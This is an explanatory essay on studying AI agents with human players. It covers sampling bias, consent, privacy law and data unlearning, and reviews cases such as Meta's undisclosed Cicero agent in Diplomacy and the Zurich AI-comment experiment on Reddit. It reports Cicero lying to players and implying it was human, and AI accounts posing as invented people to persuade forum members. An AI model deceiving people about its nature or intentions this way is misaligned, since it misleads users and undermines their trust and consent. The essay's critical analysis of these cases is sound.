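The correction makes the result less precise. Each young player counts as half a person (0.4 / 0.8) and each older player as three people (0.6 / 0.2), so the result depends heavily on the 200 older players. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The 1,000 players therefore provide about as much information as 500 people chosen at random from the population, and the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to more than 4.

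Correcting for more characteristics soon leaves too few players in each group. Five age bands, two sexes and 20 countries make 200 groups, so 1,000 players would average five per group, and many groups would be empty. The developer also has to know each player's age, sex and country, so the method doesn't work for a game without registration, like *Human or Not?*.

Post-stratification can mislead even with a large sample and complete records, because it assumes that older people who play have the same opinions as older people who don't. Suppose a tenth of older people play such games and 40% of them approve of the refusal, but only 20% of the rest would. Approval among all older people is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%. If young players are typical of young people, the true figure for the population is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 22%, or about 41%. The weighted estimate of 52% is still about 11 points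 too high, and adding a million more players would reduce the random error but leave this bias.

Weights can't correct this because the game contains no one from the missing part of the group, so the developer has to find some of those people elsewhere. The developer could ask a few hundred people chosen at random from the population, including those who never play games, to read what the ferryman did and answer the same question. If their answers matched the players' within each age group, the developer could rely more on the players. Paying non-players to try the game would be a closer comparison, though some would refuse, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

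### When the sample has to be representative

A developer needs a representative sample to find out what people value. If a company wants to know whether an assistant meant for the whole public may tell a comforting lie, players' opinions count only in proportion to their share of the public. A self-selected crowd of players is least suitable for this use, however large it is.

A studio that wants better characters for its own game has an easier task, because it needs opinions only from its players and not from people who will never play. It should still count people rather than rounds, and ask some of the players who have quit.

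Comparing agents' skill depends even less on having representative players. Two agents that face the same opponents can be ranked fairly even if those opponents are all young men from one country. The AI-built program that reached the top 100 in *Hearthstone Battlegrounds* had to beat strong players rather than typical ones. But whether an agent plays better than "people" depends on which people it played.

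Unusual players can help find failures. If one person gets an agent to reveal a secret, that proves it can happen. In the BlenderBot 3 trial, crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6% in the others. Xu and colleagues used labelled messages from the trial to retrain the bot's safety filter. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in the trial's data rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. But the old filter had been running during the trial, so the failures left in the data were the ones it had already missed.

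The trolls could not show how often ordinary users would meet such a message, because estimating that rate requires a sample that resembles the users. A developer looking for failures should still recruit people who speak different languages and try different things, even if the mix doesn't match the user population. Players who all write in English won't discover that an agent gives dangerous advice in Swahili.

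## Whether players have agreed to take part

A developer can collect careful, honest feedback from well-chosen players who don't know they are giving it. Some researchers ask for permission on a form before the game starts. Others rely on a clause in the contract that every player accepts, and a few have told people about the experiment only after it was over.

### What informed consent requires

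The Belmont Report, written in 1979 by a commission advising the United States government, sets out principles for research on people. For consent to be informed under these principles, people must be given information about the research, understand it and agree voluntarily. Federal rules also allow them to stop at any time without penalty.

Suppose a studio wants to train the language model that plays the ferryman on Ana's conversations with it. Before she starts, she needs to know that a language model plays the ferryman, that the studio will train on her words, and who else will receive them. She also has to understand this, and a link to a long contract doesn't ensure that she does. Her choice is free if she can refuse and still play, or at least refuse without losing anything she has paid for. She can withdraw her agreement later if the studio will stop using her conversations when she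 asks.

An ethics board can waive some of these requirements. American rules allow this only if the research involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain afterwards what they did. But these rules cover research that the government conducts or funds, and studies at institutions that choose to apply them more widely. So a games company studying its own players usually doesn't need a board's permission.

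### A notice, a form and a licence

To play LIGHT, people had to agree that researchers might use and publish their words, and anyone who refused lost only a free game. The weakness of this agreement is that players who changed their minds could not fully withdraw, because anyone can download the conversations and the researchers could not recall every copy.

Researchers who recruit their players can ask more of them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested an AI agent at the board game Diplomacy with people from the game's online forums. The players all knew the purpose of the study, consented to take part, and could withdraw at any time. An ethics board approved the procedures. The players earned more than $70 for a three-hour game. If stopping after two hours meant losing that whole sum, players could find it harder to leave, which is another reason to pay people for the time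 they spend.

Microsoft researchers relied on a much broader permission. The servers for Bleeding Edge, an online game launched in 2020 in which two teams of four fight each other, recorded matches so that players could rewatch them, and also to support research. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used 9,875 hours of this play, recorded between September 2020 and October 2022, to train an agent that saw the screen and used the controller as a person would. They then trained it to head for a particular exit from its starting area.

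Players had accepted an end user licence agreement (EULA), the contract for using the game, when they first logged in. The researchers also had a data-sharing agreement with the game's studio and approval from their institution's ethics board. They removed Xbox user IDs from the recordings.

This arrangement seems reasonable for the data the researchers used. A record of someone running across an island reveals little about them, and nobody is harmed when a program learns to run the same way. But the arrangement is weak as informed consent. A player who accepted the EULA in 2020 could not have known about an experiment that researchers published four years later, and refusing the EULA meant not playing. The ethics board and the data-sharing agreement protect players, but through decisions that other people made for them.

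Removing the IDs protects Ana's privacy, but if she later asks to withdraw, the researchers can't tell which of their 71,940 recordings are hers. Gameplay recordings can also be put to new uses. Microsoft has since used recordings from the same game to train Muse, a model released in February 2025 that generates gameplay.

### Cicero's place in the league

People reveal more in conversation than through their moves in a game, and they behave differently if they believe they are talking to another person. Both were problems in 2022, when Meta entered an AI agent called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and make private, non-binding promises, so each needs to win the trust of rivals who know that trust may be misplaced.

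Between 19 August and 13 October, Cicero played 40 games on the website webDiplomacy. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. If the other six players in every game were human, each person played Cicero about three times on average.

According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Meta's Diplomacy research team, webDiplomacy told users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI agents in certain kinds of game. One announcement by zultar in *AI bots on webDiplomacy* described bots that could substitute for people in "gunboat" games, in which players send no messages. Someone who relied on it would not have expected a bot that could negotiate.

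In the league, players couldn't see one another's usernames, and Meta did not tell them that an AI agent was in their game. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, but one player afterwards mentioned a suspicion that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

Meta's team said it kept Cicero's identity secret because it wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person and because it expected disclosure to make the contest unfair. People treat artificial partners differently, and a Diplomacy player whom nobody will cooperate with is likely to lose. The team had some evidence for this worry. Several players in its earlier experiments without conversation said they had tried to identify the agent to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

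After the experiments ended, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent, asked for consent to publish their conversations with Cicero, and offered ways to contact the researchers. On Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league. One researcher added that, judging by personal feedback, participants had found the event "really fun". A player in the same discussion reported doing better than Cicero twice and losing once, and did not complain.

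Cicero also depended on a much larger group of people who never played against it. The team trained its dialogue model on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 earlier games on webDiplomacy. The site removed identities and personal details before sharing the messages, and the team checked the automatic removal against 100 games that people had edited by hand. In describing these protections, the team does not mention asking the people who wrote the messages for permission.

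The team also promised that only the paper's authors would have access to the messages, and only for this research. Two years later, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* thanked Meta for access to more than 40,000 games from the same site. The acknowledgement does not specify whether the games included the messages or only the moves. If they included the messages, another group used them for a new study, though still of the same game.

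### Objections to the secret test

Meta asked for consent after the games were over, when players could still refuse to have their conversations published but it was too late to refuse to negotiate with a machine. Cicero's reported average covers all 40 games, so a player who refused publication still contributed to the main result. The paper's supplement discusses ethics at some length but doesn't mention an ethics board, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the team considered these points.

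*AI Deception* (2023) makes a different objection, that Cicero lied despite Meta's efforts to make it honest. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to trick England, promised England its protection, and then told Germany they were ready to attack. Players accept that kind of lie when they play Diplomacy. They less clearly accept another of Cicero's lies, a message implying that it was a person with a girlfriend, which the paper suggests may have increased a player's trust in Cicero as a human. The rules of Diplomacy let Ana's rivals deceive her about their plans for the North Sea, but they don't settle whether she has agreed to take part in an experiment.

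The secrecy may also have been unnecessary. Players of *Human or Not?* were all told that the stranger might be a bot, and those who met one still often took it for a person. A developer can therefore test whether an agent passes as a person while telling players that it might be present. This answers Meta's first reason better than its second, because players of *Human or Not?* were supposed to look for bots, and doing so would disrupt a game of Diplomacy.

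*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides some evidence on fairness. Its players knew the purpose of the study, and Cicero still won often enough for the researchers to describe its abilities as those of a "juggernaut". The study did not compare informed players with uninformed ones, so it can't show how much knowing the purpose changed the negotiations.

The secrecy about Cicero did little harm, since the players lost only time and perhaps a place in the rankings. But the same reasoning could justify more and more secret tests, because people would act more naturally in almost any study of social behaviour if they didn't know about it. CivAgent's developers plan to give their agents human-looking usernames to reduce bias in the data, so their consent form would need to mention these usernames.

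### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, post their opinions and ask others to persuade them otherwise. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts to test whether the comments changed anyone's mind. The forum's moderators found out only afterwards, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

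The researchers reviewed each comment before posting it, to keep out harmful or unethical material. Willison doubted that this had worked, because the accounts used invented identities, including a centre-right person, a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. For some replies, the researchers also used a language model to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

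The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Its moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer condemned the experiment and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised for any disruption, but maintained that asking for consent beforehand would have been impractical and that an ethics committee had reviewed their plans. Defenders of such experiments add that people don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator if they know someone may be trying to persuade them.

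The university said its committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It later announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult beforehand with the communities involved.

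The defence resembles Meta's but is weaker, because webDiplomacy had told its users about AI research, while r/changemyview had told its members that undisclosed AI was forbidden. The accounts also tried to change people's real opinions, in some cases after working out who they were, so a member could come away with a belief based on an invented experience. The episode shows why approval by an ethics committee can't substitute for consent, since a committee can misjudge a study and researchers can ignore its advice.

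### Terms that people noticed afterwards

Most players agree to take part by ticking a box, with no ethics committee involved. Two disputes in the summer of 2026 concerned what companies may do with data from players and their viewers.

Sega's Chaos Hunt was a treasure hunt for the 35th anniversary of Sonic the Hedgehog, in which residents of the United States scanned codes to find emeralds and could win prizes. According to Tagliaferri's *L'ARG di Sonic the Hedgehog criticato*, players who registered had to accept the terms of Community, the marketing firm that ran the hunt. The terms allowed Community to use players' data to train its own AI models. They also mentioned other companies' AI models, but with assurances about personal data.

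Hitmarker's *Sega's new Sonic "Chaos Hunt" ARG seemingly contains hidden terms* (2026) quotes the assurance as a promise of "reasonable efforts" to prohibit those companies from improving their models with personal information. It attributes the promise to Sega rather than Community, so journalists who had looked at the terms disagreed about who was making it. Critics argued that the phrase was not binding. That probably goes too far, since a court can enforce a promise to make reasonable efforts, but the promise only requires an attempt to stop the companies.

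Players would have learned less from Community's other document, its *Privacy Policy* (2026). It covers messages, dates of birth, locations and conclusions the firm draws about people, such as that someone loves chocolate. It lists research and improving the service among the firm's purposes but doesn't mention training AI. People can ask for deletion by email, but the firm's clients may keep their own copies, so someone who wanted everything deleted would have to know who held copies and write to each of them.

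Some fans were angry to find AI training in an Easter egg hunt, while one replied that anyone complaining on Twitter was already using a site that did the same. Neither report includes a reply from Sega. VGC's *Sega claims it’s being ‘very cautious’ about AI* (2026) reports that the company said in October it would not entrust the creative side of its games to AI, but that policy is about making games rather than players' data.

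The dispute at Twitch affected far more people. Twitch is a site owned by Amazon where people broadcast themselves playing games while viewers chat. On 12 August, Twitch added a setting that let Amazon train generative AI models on a channel's streams, recordings, clips, images and chat. The setting was on by default and hard to find, according to *Twitch Is Now Using Your Content To Train Amazon AI Models* (Zwiezen, 2026). Engadget's *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models* explains that turning it off prevents only future training of this kind, and that other AI features, such as automatic captions, continue.

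Twitch defended the arrangement by saying that a streamer's voice could help improve captions across Amazon. Its chief product officer, Mike Minton, said during a livestream that he was comfortable with the training and would not opt out. The head of community, Mary Kish, said she had opted out. When asked why the setting was on by default, Minton said "if it was opt in, nobody would opt in", according to HotHardware's *Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training* (2026).

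Minton's answer undermines any claim that people who left the setting alone had agreed. It doesn't prove that they would all refuse, because many people never change a default, whichever way it is set. Twitch could find out by asking every streamer to choose yes or no, with neither answer selected in advance. YouTube comes closer to this for training by outside companies. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, creators must turn the setting on and can select which companies to allow. The two settings are not equivalent, though, because YouTube's covers training by third parties, whereas Amazon owns Twitch.

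TechSpot (2026) reported that Amazon had been training on Twitch content for years before the new setting appeared. According to eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default*, Minton did not know what Amazon might already have used.

On 20 August a streamer sued both companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training*, the lawsuit alleges that Twitch changed its terms the day it announced the setting. The old terms let Twitch use people's content in connection with making money from Twitch, and the new ones extend this to its affiliates' business. The old licence also ended when someone deleted the content or closed their account. The streamer's lawyers argue that Twitch would not have needed the new wording if the old terms had allowed the training. Twitch could answer that it was only spelling out a right it already had. Either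 way, people who accepted the old terms had not read the new ones when they did so.

A viewer who has opted out can still have their chat messages used if they post them in the channel of someone who hasn't opted out. When a viewer asked what would happen if two streamers with different settings appeared together, Minton called it a "good question" but had no answer.

Any multiplayer game with an LLM agent has the same difficulty. If each player independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to let their conversations be used for training, everyone agrees in about 41% of four-person sessions and 21% of seven-person sessions. A developer who respects every refusal has to discard the remaining sessions or remove the lines of the players who refused, which may make the rest hard to follow. LIGHT avoided this problem by pairing each player with a model.

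A Sony patent on paying players for their data drew attention the same month. It concerns a different complaint, that companies profit from play without sharing the proceeds. Payment could make the exchange fairer, but it wouldn't tell players what their data will be used for.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including consent. Consent must be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give, and the company must ask for it separately from other matters. A clause deep in an end-user license agreement (EULA) would probably not meet those conditions.

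A company may not need consent, because it can also rely on a "legitimate interest" if the processing is necessary and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Europe's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest could cover training AI models, depending in part on what people could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a German court refused to stop Meta from training on users' public posts, noting among other things that users could object. A studio might therefore lawfully train on data from players who have not agreed, as long as it informs them and lets them object. Information about health, sexuality or political opinions has stronger protection, and players can reveal all of these in a long role-play session.

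The European Union's AI Act adds a duty to disclose the AI itself. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people so that those people are told by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A studio that hid an agent like Cicero in a commercial game for European players would probably break this rule, even if it told everyone at the end of the season. The act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a university might still be able to run such a test, subject to data protection law and its ethics board.

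In the United States, the clearest protection is for children. The federal rule on children's online privacy covers services aimed at children under 13 and services whose operators know they have users of that age. An amended version took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need separate, verifiable consent from a parent before they share a child's information with another company, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, has stated that training AI doesn't qualify for that exception. Voiceprints also count as personal information, which matters for games where children talk aloud to a character.

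The requirement for separate consent doesn't apply when a studio trains its own model, though the studio still needs a parent's permission to collect the data. The requirement also gives little protection to teenagers. And if a game doesn't require registration, as *Human or Not?* didn't, its operators cannot tell which players are children.

### Taking data back out of a model

If Ana asks the studio to delete her conversations, it can quickly erase them from its database and leave them out of the next training set. But training has already adjusted the current model's parameters in response to everyone's conversations, including hers, and her influence isn't stored in a separate part that could be deleted. The only sure way to remove it is to retrain from a version that was never trained on her data. Faster "unlearning" methods are meant to make the finished model behave as if it had never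 been trained on her conversations, but it is hard to check that none of their influence remains.

For most players, the remaining influence is tiny. One person's few hundred lines among Cicero's 12.9 million would hardly change how it negotiates. But a language model sometimes memorises rare passages, and an attacker can extract them, so never training on Ana's address protects her better than promising to delete it later. Meta's team gave this risk as a reason for removing personal details before training, when it is still simple to do.

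The way a developer retrains the model also affects how long deleted conversations influence it. If every round starts from the original model and uses the current data, deleted conversations lose their influence at the next round. With monthly retraining, Ana would wait a month at most. If each round continues from the previous model, her lines can keep influencing it indefinitely, even after they are deleted from the database.

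Under the GDPR, people who withdraw consent can usually have their data erased, but withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. Regulators can go further when a company had no right to the data. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled charges that its Kurbo app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The settlement required it to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A studio that trains a model on players' data without their consent therefore risks losing the model as well as the data.

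### When terms are enough, and when to ask

People who favor relying on clear terms can point to drawbacks of asking players more questions. Every extra question drives some people away, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Telling people about training can also change how they behave, as it did in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining experiments. When the data are controller movements with the names removed, a separate form would prevent almost no harm. The AI Act's disclosure duty adds little when a character is obviously a machine.

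Those who want separate consent have the better argument when the data comes from conversations. Ana can predict fairly well what someone might learn from how she jumps, but not what she will tell a ferryman in her third hour of play. A character can also draw out personal details that the EULA didn't list. The studio could ask on one short screen, apart from the EULA, whether it may train on her conversations, and let her play whatever she answers. It would get less data, but from people who had agreed to provide it.

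A studio that uses hidden agents needs to ask players about them separately, because someone may be willing to share conversations but not to be fooled, or the reverse. In one workable design, the studio asks players at the start of a season whether they will accept occasional games with an unidentified AI agent. Those who refuse play only with people or labeled agents. After each game, the program reveals which player was the agent and offers to delete the conversation. The studio keeps new conversations out of training for about 30 days, so a player who asks for deletion within that time can withdraw completely.

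General consent of this kind need not lead players to spend every game trying to identify an agent. Suppose the studio announces that one game in five will contain one agent among the seven players. Before the game begins, the chance that any particular opponent of Ana's is the agent is 1/5 × 1/6, or about 3%. If she refuses to cooperate with someone merely on suspicion, she will usually turn away a person who could have helped her. Some players would still try to identify agents, but researchers could measure the change by using the site's records to compare how often people formed alliances before and after the announcement.

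If the agent were revealed after each game, regular players would learn to recognise its style. Meta avoided this by waiting until its research was over, which left the earliest players uninformed for about eight weeks. A studio could compromise by revealing agents once a week, as long as it had told players about the delay and did not train on their conversations in the meantime.

In the European Union, even this design may not be lawful for a commercial game. The AI Act appears to require that Ana be told she is dealing with an AI, and a notice that some opponents may be artificial doesn't tell her that. A studio there could label its agents and accept that players will treat them differently. If the agents will also be labelled after release, testing them with labels is more useful anyway, because it measures how people behave towards a partner they know is a machine.
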